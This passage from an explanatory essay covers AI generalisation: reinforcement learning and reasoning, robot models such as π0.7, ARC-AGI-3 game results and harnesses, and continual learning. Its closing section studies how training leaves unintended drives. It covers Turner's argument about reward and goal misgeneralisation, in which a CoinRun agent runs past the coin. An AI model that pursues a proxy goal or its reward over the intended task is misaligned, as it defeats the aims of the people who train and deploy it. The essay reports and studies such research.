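where $z$ is the list of properties, $G(z)$ is the picture they produce and $z_i$ is one property, such as colour. The generators learned colour sooner when the red and blue were further apart. Vague captions slowed them down. When the team removed the word "red" from more and more captions of red triangles, a request for a blue triangle produced purple ones and eventually red ones.

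Most of these pictures were simple shapes, but the team found something similar with photographs of faces. After two million training steps, a generator still didn't produce women with hats when asked, although it could produce them when the team changed its internal activity. A model's failure to produce a new combination when asked is therefore weak evidence that it can't.

### Whether rewards add skills

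Researchers had a related dispute in 2025 about whether reinforcement learning teaches language models new skills or makes them use their existing ones more often. This training rewards correct final answers, often in mathematics or programming, and it clearly raises scores.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared models before and after such training by giving them many attempts at each problem. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each try, the chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is

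$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose training raises $p$, the chance of success on a single try, from 30% to 90% on one problem but lowers it from 2% to zero on another. With one try per problem, the average success rate rises from 16% to 45%. With 256 tries per problem, the original model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only the first.

Yue and colleagues found that models trained with a reward did better than the original models when each had one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many. They concluded that the reward had mostly made the models better at finding solutions they could already reach, and had narrowed the range of problems they could solve.

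Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) replied in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* with an experiment that controlled which skills the model had. They taught a language model a set of made-up functions that change strings of letters, with names that didn't reveal what the functions did. One function might double every letter and another might reverse the string. Applying the first and then the second turns "car" into "ccaarr" and then "rraacc". The model first learned the functions one at a time. The researchers then rewarded it for correctly solving problems that nested two of them.

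After being rewarded for solving problems that nested two functions, the model could nest functions it had never seen together. It also improved on problems with three or more nested functions, for which it had never been rewarded. Neither rewards for single functions nor training the model to imitate correct solutions to the same nested problems had this effect. The ability to nest also carried over to a different kind of puzzle, provided the model already had the basic skills for it.

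The two results are compatible. Yue and colleagues used problems that the original models could often solve given enough tries, so there was little chance to detect a new skill. Yuan and colleagues argue that when the problems are hard enough, the trained model's advantage grows with more attempts. Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) also found in *ProRL* that much longer training on more varied problems let a small model solve some problems that the original never solved.

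Reinforcement learning needs an occasional success to build on, because a model that always fails never receives a reward. A robot rewarded for a clean car, for example, would learn nothing if its random attempts never got as far as filling the bucket. A model can get these successes on problems that nest two functions, and the skill then extends to harder ones.

### A robot that learned from other robots

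Robots have been slower than language models to combine skills. π0.7, which the American company Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026, is one of the best-known attempts to change that.

π0.7 has about five billion weights. Four billion come from Google's Gemma 3, the network it started from, and a smaller network of 860 million weights produces the movements. The model receives views from up to four cameras, with a few seconds of history, and outputs 50 small movements at a time. These cover about one second of action on most of the robots, and the robot carries out 15 or 25 of them before the model plans again.

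Training adjusts the weights to raise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_{t-T:t}, C_t)\right]$$

which is the average log-probability that the policy $\pi_\theta$ gives to the recorded actions $a$ over the next $H$ steps, given recent observations $o$ and a prompt $C_t$. (In practice, the training uses an approximation.) The prompt is the unusual part. As well as the task, it can contain the current step, the speed and quality of the recording, whether the robot was making a mistake, and pictures of what the scene should look like in a few seconds.

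The extra detail lets the model learn from very mixed recordings. If one person lifts a shirt by the left sleeve and another by the right, a model that can't tell the two methods apart may reach for a point between the sleeves. Ai and colleagues trained versions of π0.7 on increasingly large sets of laundry data, whose average quality fell as they grew. Performance kept improving when the data included labels for speed and quality, but without the labels, adding the poorer recordings could make it worse. When the robot is working, the prompt specifies top quality and no mistakes.

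A separate model with 14 billion weights generates the pictures of the near future. It was trained on web images and videos, so it can add knowledge that the robot recordings lack. These pictures enabled a robot to move food from a microwave to a fridge, although the team had collected data only on moving food from the fridge to the microwave.

In the best-known test, a robot had to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which the team had collected no demonstrations. When the team only told it to do the task, the robot managed part of it after a few false starts. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps, with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The team then used those instructions to train a second model to give the robot its next step, and the robot did about as well without the person.

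After a long search, Ai and colleagues found two air fryer recordings of their own, both of a robot closing one. They also found related examples in DROID, a public collection of robot recordings, though people often describe the first two as the only ones. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in one DROID clip, a robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside. Replacing a bottle with a sweet potato requires much less generalization than working out how to use an unfamiliar machine.

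The person also supplied much of what a combined task, such as washing a car, requires beyond its separate skills. The robot had to find the handle and fit its movements to the fryer, but the person told it the order of the steps. It also didn't need to judge when the potato was cooked, because the scoring ended when the fryer was closed. The test is good evidence that π0.7 can adapt movements to a new object, but weaker evidence that it can work out a new procedure.

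The evidence from laundry is stronger. Most of the folding data came from a small, light robot with two arms. The team then tested π0.7 on folding T-shirts with a pair of large industrial arms, for which they had no laundry data. With the help of the generated pictures, it succeeded 80% of the time.

The team gave the same job to ten of their most experienced operators, who control robots remotely. The operators had folded shirts with the small robot but never with the large one, and they succeeded 80.6% of the time over three attempts each. This compares π0.7 with people who were new to the large robot and would probably have improved with practice.

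The small robot's operators usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 made the large arms grip from straight above, which suited them better. Copying the small robot's movements would therefore not have been enough. The transfer was near in that the task was the same as in training, but far in that the robot's body was very different.

π0.7 could also do some short new jobs without coaching, such as wiping a pair of headphones with a cloth. Its evaluation even included a relative of car washing, in which a robot sprays a glass door, wipes it dry and loses a point if it leaves any drops. A car would be a smaller step from there than from wiping a table.

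Overall, Ai and colleagues report success rates of 60–80% on unseen tasks or unseen pairings of task and robot, compared with over 90% on many tasks and pairings seen in training. The gap grows when a job has many steps. If washing a car took five steps, each with an independent 80% chance of success, the robot would finish the job about 33% of the time, compared with 59% if each step had a 90% chance.

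They also admit that they can't be sure which tasks are unseen. Their data are so large and varied that a related skill may appear under another label or in the background of another task. They argue that compositional generalisation consists of remixing such skills, and that the practical benefit is the same whether or not a task is truly unseen. That is reasonable if the goal is only to have the robot complete a task, such as cooking a sweet potato. But whether the robot needs a close match somewhere in its data matters a lot for predicting what it will do in a new situation.

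### Tests where the training data are known

Controlling everything the robot sees avoids this problem. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* with a simulated arm that puts one of four objects into one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons. That makes $4 \times 4 \times 4 = 64$ tasks.

They first trained a policy on only four tasks, chosen so that each object, container and button appeared once. It did well on those four and succeeded on 0.4% of the others. They then gave it a single demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, and success on the other 60 rose to 54.7%. A new policy trained from scratch on the same total number of demonstrations did much worse. The original policy had therefore learned how to pick, place and press, but not how to select the right movements for an unfamiliar instruction. (The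 54.7% isn't itself a score on unseen combinations, since the policy had by then seen each of them once.)

Choosing the training tasks better largely avoided the failure. Each task combines an object, a container and a button, so it contains three pairs of these elements. There are 48 possible pairs, and 16 well-chosen tasks can cover each one exactly once. A policy trained on 16 such tasks succeeded 78.2% of the time on the 48 tasks it had never seen, about the same as the overall score of a policy trained on all 64.

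Covering pairs matters most when one step depends on another. In a second experiment, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named only the second container. The policy made fewer mistakes when its training covered more pairs of first object and second container. A policy given only the current step's instruction couldn't solve this reliably even with full coverage, because it lacked the information about which container to leave free. Similarly, people washing a car start with the roof because they will wash the doors later.

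In *MESA*, Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested larger robot models in simulation. The best model they trained was π0.5, the predecessor of π0.7, which they didn't include. With one arm, π0.5 succeeded on 62.8% of attempts at trained tasks and 46.7% of attempts at new combinations. With two arms, the rates were 68.7% and 37.5%.

Some of the new combinations had more steps than the trained tasks, so novelty may not explain the whole drop. A useful comparison is OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, which the researchers let control the two-arm robot through software commands without training it on any of the tasks.

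| Two-arm tasks | π0.5 | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in π0.5's training | 68.7% | 41.2% |
| New combinations | 37.5% | 34.7% |
| New kinds of object | 18.6% | 52.4% |

All of these tasks were new to GPT-6.1-Sol, and its score fell by only 6.5 points on the combinations, compared with 31.2 for π0.5. This suggests most of π0.5's drop came from the combinations being new to it, though the two models may not find the same tasks hard. GPT-6.1-Sol was clumsy at passing objects between hands and operating things with moving parts, but it had no trouble with unfamiliar objects. Its broad training seems to have given it concepts that π0.5's robot data did not provide.

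Adding demonstrations of 736 extra tasks left π0.5's score on new one-arm combinations almost unchanged, at 45.6%. By contrast, π0.7 did clearly worse on new short tasks when its developers removed the most varied fifth of its data than when they removed a random fifth. The results may differ because the 736 extra tasks reused the same verbs with different objects. The results of Wang and colleagues suggest that the benefit of additional data depends on whether they cover the pairings the new task requires, which a larger number of tasks doesn't guarantee.

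Another common failure occurs between steps. In *World Action Planner*, Zhang, Huang and Du (2026) trained the robot model π0.5 on single tasks and then asked it to do two in a row. It completed 9.6% of these double tasks, often finishing the first task and then hardly moving. None of its demonstrations began where the first task ended, so it had never learned how to get from there to the start of the second.

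Zhang and colleagues instead had Gemini 3.0 Flash propose the next movement. A world model then generated a video of what would happen, and Gemini used the video to correct the plan before the robot moved. This system completed 72% of the double tasks, compared with 42% for the same planner without the videos. When a real robot had to put a can in a basket, the success rates were 65% and 10%. However, the researchers designed the planning stages by hand, and generating the videos takes time.

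Memory is another obstacle to washing a car, because the robot has to move around it. Salimpour and Hazara (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?*, trained models to drive a robot to three objects in a given order. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 did well on the orders it was trained on and failed on new ones. π0.5 followed new orders but didn't always complete the sequence. None of the five models showed reliable memory of an object once it had left the camera's view, which would make it hard to keep track of whether the far side of a car still needed washing.

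### New results in mathematics

Mathematics is a stricter test of the claim that models only reproduce what they were shown, because a proof of something nobody had proved can't have been in the training data. In 1946, the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can have five such pairs, if they form two equilateral triangles that share a side. For large $n$, Erdős found that a suitably scaled square grid gives about

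$$n^{1 + c/\log\log n}$$

pairs, where $c$ is a constant. This grows only slightly faster than $n$, and he conjectured that no arrangement does much better.

In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim about when polynomial equations can be reversed, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but highly unlikely to be found by brute force.

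These results refute the claim in its literal form. The models probably did recombine known methods in much of their work, but so do most human mathematicians, whose new proofs consist largely of familiar kinds of step in an order nobody had tried. The models had to find the order themselves, whereas a person supplied it in the air fryer example.

Mathematics is also a favourable case, because a proof has a clear stopping condition and a failed attempt does little harm. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI posted an unreleased model's solutions or progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 problems it had worked on in October 2026. A success rate of about 9% is very useful when somebody can check the answers and discard the failures. It would be much less useful in a robot washing a car, because the robot can't undo a scratch.

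## How a system works out unstated rules and goals while in use

The models that solved open problems in mathematics had to find their own solutions, but people had stated the problems for them. A person playing an unfamiliar video game without instructions must work out both what the buttons do and what counts as winning. In March 2026, language models failed almost completely at games like this. By autumn, the best models needed fewer moves than most human testers, although their weights did not change while they played.

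### A rule inferred from three cases

This ability depends on in-context learning, a change in a model's behaviour caused by what it has just read or done, with its weights unchanged. Suppose a prompt introduces an invented operation:

- florp 3 gives 7
- florp 5 gives 11
- florp 8 gives 17

The prompt ends with a request for florp 10. A current language model will almost certainly answer 21, because doubling the number and adding one fits all three cases. Nobody defined "florp" this way in the training data, so the model must get the rule from the prompt.

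Three examples don't determine a rule. If a prompt pairs 3 with 7, 5 with 11 and 8 with 17, the rule could be "double the number and add one" or "take the smallest prime number greater than twice the number". For 10, the first rule gives 21 and the second gives 23. The model is more likely to answer 21 because its earlier training made simple arithmetic more probable than odd rules about primes. So in-context learning, like training, needs an inductive bias, and here that bias is largely learned. The three examples are also demonstrations, so this is explicit teaching that takes place after training.

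In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Brown, Mann and colleagues found that GPT-3 could pick up many tasks from a few examples, although OpenAI had trained it only to predict text. Training on prediction favours this ability because each document has its own rules, which help predict what comes next. For example, a novel keeps using the names it introduces, and a manual keeps using the terms it defines on page one.

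Chan, Santoro and colleagues tested this explanation in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), using sequences of handwritten characters with labels. Networks learned to get the labels from the current sequence when characters appeared in bursts and many were rare. They memorised the labels in their weights instead when the data had a few common characters spread evenly.

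### What happens inside the model

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues traced part of the ability to induction heads, small units of the attention mechanism, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). An induction head finds earlier places where the current word appeared and raises the probability of whatever came next there. If a story has mentioned "Zorvan Pell" once, the head makes "Pell" more likely the next time "Zorvan" comes up. These heads form during a short stretch of training in which models also become much better at using earlier text. In small models, switching the heads off removed much of the improvement. For large models, the evidence is mostly that the heads and the improvement appear together.

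Simple copying can't produce the answer 21, which appears nowhere in the prompt. Todd, Li and colleagues describe a more abstract mechanism in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), in which a few attention heads condense the examples in a prompt into a representation of the task. They gave models lists of word pairs, such as opposites, and averaged the output of these heads. When they added the result to a model's activity on a prompt without examples, the model tended to give the opposite of the word in that prompt.

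A third account compares in-context learning with ordinary training. Suppose the rule is $y = wx$ and $w$ is unknown. Training could start at $w = 0$ and take one step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the average squared error on $N$ examples. The new weight and the prediction for a new case $x$ are then

$$w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i x_i y_i, \qquad \hat{y} = wx = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x)$$

With the examples 1 → 2 and 2 → 4 and a step of 0.4, $w$ is $0.2 \times (2 + 8) = 2$, so the prediction for 3 is 6. The second formula gives the same prediction without storing $w$. It compares the new case with each earlier one and adds up the earlier answers, weighted by those comparisons, as a simplified attention layer does. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues showed that small networks trained on such problems learn to do nearly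 this calculation. Researchers disagree about whether large language models do anything similar with ordinary text.

Whatever the mechanism, a rule or goal that a model works out from a prompt lasts only as long as the prompt stays in its context. A prompt works at once, whereas changing the weights takes many examples and affects everything the model does afterwards.

DeepMind trained its Adaptive Agent directly for this kind of adaptation. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes how the agent moved through simulated rooms where certain objects turned into others when brought together. The agent often couldn't see the rules for these changes, but it got several tries at each task and kept its memory between them. After training on a very wide range of tasks, it improved at new ones within a few tries, about as fast as human players and without any change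 to its weights. However, DeepMind gave the agent its goal in each task and had rewarded it for adapting.

### Games without instructions

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the computer scientist François Chollet, proposes a way to measure such adaptation. It defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it already knows and how much practice it has had. On this view, skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough data or hand-written rules. AlphaZero, for example, became superb at chess only after millions of practice games.

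Chollet's first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, and its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, resemble the florp example but use pictures. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair becomes the second, and applies the change to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, replaces the examples with 135 small games with no stated rules or objectives. Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid in 16 colours and offers a few actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell, and nothing moves until the player acts. The designers left out letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that players could rely only on basic ideas about objects, shapes, physics and purposeful behaviour.

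The score compares the number of moves an AI makes with the number a person needed. Ten members of the public try each game, and the baseline for a level comes from a person in the upper half of those who finished it. If that person took $h$ moves and the AI takes $a$, the AI's score for the level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

with a cap slightly above human performance. Taking 20 moves where the person took 10 earns 25%, and taking 100 earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, an agent that matches the person on the first three and then gets stuck scores $(1+2+3)/15 = 40\%$.

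The score counts only moves, so a model can reason for any length of time between them without lowering its score. The score measures only part of what Chollet means by efficiency. It also excludes cost, which was about $340 per game for GPT-6 Astra's best run.

The test's standard prompt gives every model the goal of winning, and the model has to work out what winning consists of. The foundation therefore overstates what the test requires when it writes that a player has to choose targets using "its own intrinsic drive and environmental cues". Any aim the model arrives at, such as copying a pattern, serves the instruction to win and lapses when the game ends, so it isn't a drive in the sense used here.

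### The paint game

One of the public games, cd82, contains a container and a small pattern in the top left corner. One key turns the container and another applies paint. The direction the container faces determines which side receives the paint. Nothing marks the pattern as a target. To finish the level, the player has to guess that it is one, then turn the container and apply paint until they have copied it.

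ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 recorded attempts at the foundation's games. In the game cd82, Claude Opus 4.7 had noticed by its fourth move that one key turned a container, and by its sixth that another applied paint. It never connected these facts with the pattern in the corner and scored zero. GPT-5.5 treated the game as a sand simulation or a colour-flooding puzzle.

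Both models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves testing those games' rules. Their broad training gave them concepts to work with, but it also led them to wrong guesses like these.

Winning a level with a wrong theory of the rules could make the next level harder. In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 completed the first level in 37 moves on the theory that clicking teleported its character. That theory worked as well as the right one on the first level, much as following the white line or the grass verge produced the same steering in New Jersey. The second level required Opus 4.7 to push shapes and match them to outlines, and it never recovered.

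A video in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows GPT-5.6 Sol completing all six levels of one game when the software around it preserved its earlier reasoning. No leading model had passed the game's first level in the standard setup.

### From half a per cent to a perfect score

The table gives scores on 55 games that the foundation keeps private and uses to test commercial models. In the standard setup, a model carries forward the notes it writes. In the other setup, the developer's own software also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when it gets long. The later figures come from ARC Prize's *Results* and from *ARC Prize 2026*, where Faisal (2026) reported on the results that the foundation released on 4 December.

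| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard setup | Reasoning preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

A score of 100% means that the model finished every level and, on balance, needed no more moves than the human baseline. That is better than a typical person would do. The foundation says people can solve every game, but it required only two of the ten testers to finish each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games, which are easier. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra beat the median tester on 96% of levels, which is consistent with its higher score but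 not its lower one.

Many smaller models still fail. In November, Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 61.3% and 2.82% on the same tests. Inferring a rule from examples therefore seems much easier than finding one by experiment. However, the foundation's table omits the setup, and poor memory may account for part of the difference.

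The foundation also runs contests in which systems must work offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%. On ARC-AGI-2, Yi-Chia Chen's system reached 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 24% a year earlier.

### Why memory matters so much

When OpenAI looked into Sol's 7.8% result, it found that the standard software deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still had its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again each time. The software also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ cells, so even at one character per cell the record can hold at most 42 pictures, while a good player needs about 50 moves for the sixth level of one public game.

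An experiment is useful only to a player who remembers the result. A player who presses each of five keys once learns what they all do in five moves. If they forget, they have to press the keys again, and because the score is squared, taking twice as many moves earns a quarter of the marks.

OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning from one move to the next and summarised old messages instead of deleting them. After these two changes, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

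GPT-6 Astra's results show the same dependence. In the standard setup, its score rose from 38.6% at medium reasoning effort to 62.7% at maximum, while the cost fell from $48,090 to $26,098 because better reasoning saved moves. With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored between 98.4% and 99.9% across the same range of effort. It still scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That run would have produced little private reasoning to preserve, so much of the benefit probably came from keeping a better record of the game itself.

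### What the models write down

In the standard setup, a model relies heavily on its own notes, and those notes improved a great deal during 2026. ARC Prize found that Astra described how each game worked as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. A few weeks earlier, Claude Opus 5 had written equations for reflections, which ARC Prize's researchers had not seen a model do before, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

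The game ar25, in which movements are mirrored, illustrates why an equation helps. If the mirror line is at column $c$, an object at column $x$ has its reflection at

$$x' = 2c - x$$

With the line at column 30, an object at column 25 has its reflection at column 35. In the second level the player can move the line. A player who knows the equation only has to change $c$, while someone who had memorised where the reflection appeared for each position would have to start again. Opus 4.7, which had recognised the mirroring by its fourth move, discovered at step 227 of its run that the line in the second level could be moved, but then began following imaginary rules about punching holes.

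These notes are good evidence that the model has a concept, because they pick out a kind of thing and the model uses them to predict and plan. They are also better evidence than an explanation the model gives afterward, because its next move partly depends on them. Researchers could test this by changing one rule in the notes and seeing whether the model's play changes to match, as they did when they changed Othello-GPT's internal board. But a concept can be clear and useful for a while and still be wrong, as Opus 4.7's teleporting theory was.

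### Whether the score belongs to the software

TNW objects that Astra's 99.9% came from an assembled system, while OpenAI sells a model. The software around a model, called a harness, can contain much of the intelligence. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of its public games, then tried them on the others. One harness took Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Its builders had evidently supplied a strategy that suited only some games.

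More general harnesses have done better. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes Schema, software that makes a model write each game's rules as a computer program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and plan by running it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games with Schema, compared with 13.3% in the standard setup. When games went badly, the team reran them with more reasoning effort and kept the higher score, so the result doesn't purely measure first attempts. Even so, the same model, with the same weights, did much better when the software forced it to test its theories.

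Chollet separates harnesses that people build for the benchmark, or that contain knowledge of its format, from general settings available to every customer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he accepts general settings if developers report the settings and the cost. Preserving a model's reasoning is a general setting. It gives the model no information about the paint game and removes a handicap that no human tester had.

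Memory alone also isn't enough for a high score. With similar settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the easier public games, while GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the harder private ones. In the standard setup, the best score rose from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November. Better models must therefore account for much of the progress, and TNW itself calls the like-for-like rise from 7.8% to 62.7% enormous.

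Training on similar games is harder to rule out. There is evidence of such training for the older ARC puzzles, since Google's Gemini 3 once used the colour names they assign to numbers, although the prompt hadn't given them. Anthropic finished Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3 became public and could have rewarded the model for exploring games of the same type. The Decoder compared Opus 5's results on ARC-AGI-3 with those on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by the researcher Guanghan Ning. The improvement over Opus 4.8 was much smaller on Witness. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness game with common mechanics before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 in one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that a single odd game may mean little.

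Practice of this kind would change what the scores show. The models would still have had to discover the untaught rules of each private game, but developers would have taught them the habit of discovering rules in similar games, as Lake and Baroni taught their network to combine words. It is uncertain how well that habit carries over to settings unlike the games. Every ARC-AGI-3 game has fixed rules and a definite end, and the foundation doesn't claim that the test captures the open-endedness of the real world.

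### What remains after the game

Mastering the paint game doesn't change a model's weights, so if somebody restarts it without its notes, it has to work everything out again. A child who discovers that soap loosens mud usually still remembers it the next weekend.

The simplest remedy is to save the agent's notes outside the model's context. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent that tries a few moves at a time and stores confirmed rules, rejected theories and reusable scripts in files, which remain available when the model's context fills up and a new one begins. This agent scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard without training on the test games. Alexis Fox and colleagues, who won first prize in the foundation's contest for papers, instead gave a model the complete history of what it had seen and done and let it search that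 history with code.

Files work well for anything a model can put into words or code. A household robot could note that it should rinse off grit before wiping. It would have more trouble writing down how hard to press a sponge on a curved door, which people learn largely by feel. Learning skills like that probably requires changing the model's weights.

Some systems change their weights during use. In test-time training, which helped contestants reach 53.5% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2024, the system makes variations of a puzzle's few examples, for instance by rotating the grids or swapping colours. It trains on them briefly and then answers. The changes are usually discarded before the next puzzle, so the system doesn't carry over what it learned.

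Keeping the changes risks what researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a system has one weight $w$, and its loss is $(w-1)^2$ on an old task and $(w-3)^2$ on a new one. After learning the old task, $w$ is 1. Training on the new task alone moves it to 3, and the loss on the old task goes from 0 to 4. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2017), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the old value. In this example the system would minimise

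$$(w-3)^2 + \lambda (w-1)^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 1$, the best value is $w = 2$, and the loss on each task is 1. A single weight can only split the difference. A large network has more room, so their method penalises changes most in the weights that matter most to the old task.

More recent work uses in-context learning to guide the change. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues put a demonstration in a model's prompt and treat the result as a teacher for the same model without the demonstration. The student writes its own answer, and training lowers

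$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x, c)\big)$$

This measures how far the student's next-word probabilities, given only the task $x$, are from the teacher's, given both the task and the demonstration $c$. The model's weights gradually change so that it can do without the demonstration what it could previously do only with it. The method caused less forgetting than ordinary training on the same demonstrations, and a single model learned several skills in sequence without losing the earlier ones.

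Someone still has to provide the demonstrations, and the paint game comes with none. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik have proposed systems that would choose what to learn from. A model could, for example, train on its own notes after each game, but it would need a way to tell which notes were right. Winning a level would not be enough evidence, because Opus 4.7 had just won one when it wrongly concluded that clicking teleported its character.

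## How training produces drives that nobody specified

A model playing the paint game tries to win because its prompt tells it to, and that aim ends with the game. Training can also leave tendencies in a system's weights that persist from one task to the next. Developers choose these tendencies only indirectly, through the rewards and examples they select, and sometimes get ones they never intended.

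### What a reward does to a policy

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that rewarding a reinforcement learning agent shapes its policy but does not necessarily make reward the policy's goal. On his view, it is usually a mistake to describe such an agent as trying to maximise its reward, as textbooks often do.

His argument starts from what the training procedure does with the number. In a simple version of the methods he has in mind, an agent in situation $s$ takes action $a$ and receives reward $R$, and its weights $\theta$ then change by

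$$\Delta\theta = \eta\, R\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gave to that action, and $\eta$ is a small step size. Moving the weights along the gradient makes the action more likely. The reward only scales this movement, or reverses it if the reward is negative. The agent doesn't need to represent the reward or even receive it as an input.

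Turner imagines a person who trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the AI later works out what the button does, it could press the button itself. But its training has strengthened computations about rubbish, not about buttons, so Turner sees no particular reason why it would.

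Turner argues that training selects for agents that pursue anything that always accompanies reward as strongly as it selects for agents that pursue reward itself. He is answering the objection that training should produce agents that care about reward because it selects for agents that get a lot of it. For example, if the goal is the only red object in the room, an agent that seeks red objects will do as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet most people don't try to have as many as possible.

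Turner also gives a test in which a system must choose between getting the reward and finishing the task. A true reward optimiser would reliably choose the reward. In the rubbish example, it would press the button and leave the floor dirty.

The argument has limits, because some algorithms provably converge on whatever behaviour earns the most reward if they explore enough. Turner replies that the proofs don't apply to real agents, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. *When is reward ever the optimization target* records an objection from the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Turner also said he had not yet analysed what happens when developers train a language model with rewards. Such a model has already learned from text about rewards and AI systems that pursue them, so training might strengthen thoughts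 about reward from the start.

A trained agent may or may not adopt its reward as its goal. To find out what it pursues, researchers have to test it in a situation where the reward is separated from the things that usually accompany it.

### Running past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent trained to play a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin, which is the only way to score. The agent trained on 100,000 computer-generated levels, and in every one the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. An agent trying to get the coin would therefore have earned the same reward during training as one trying to go right.

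When the team moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. It had kept its skills, and still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies on the way. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system in a new situation competently pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only during training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* and found that the agent got almost as much reward when the coin was invisible. Most of the coins it collected were ones it happened to bump into.

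Heading for the end wall would also have worked in the training levels. To test whether the agent was doing that or simply going right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and continued through it every time.

The training method also used a second network, called the critic, which helps to train the policy by estimating how much reward is still to come. Its estimates were highest at the end of the level, just before the wall, and a coin on the screen made no discernible difference to them. A correct reward had therefore produced a critic that favoured the wall and a policy that favoured going right, and neither responded much to the coin.

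### Mazes, keys and a bad guide

In another experiment by the same team, the agent was a mouse that earned a reward for reaching cheese in a maze. The cheese was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers moved it, the mouse went to the corner anyway.

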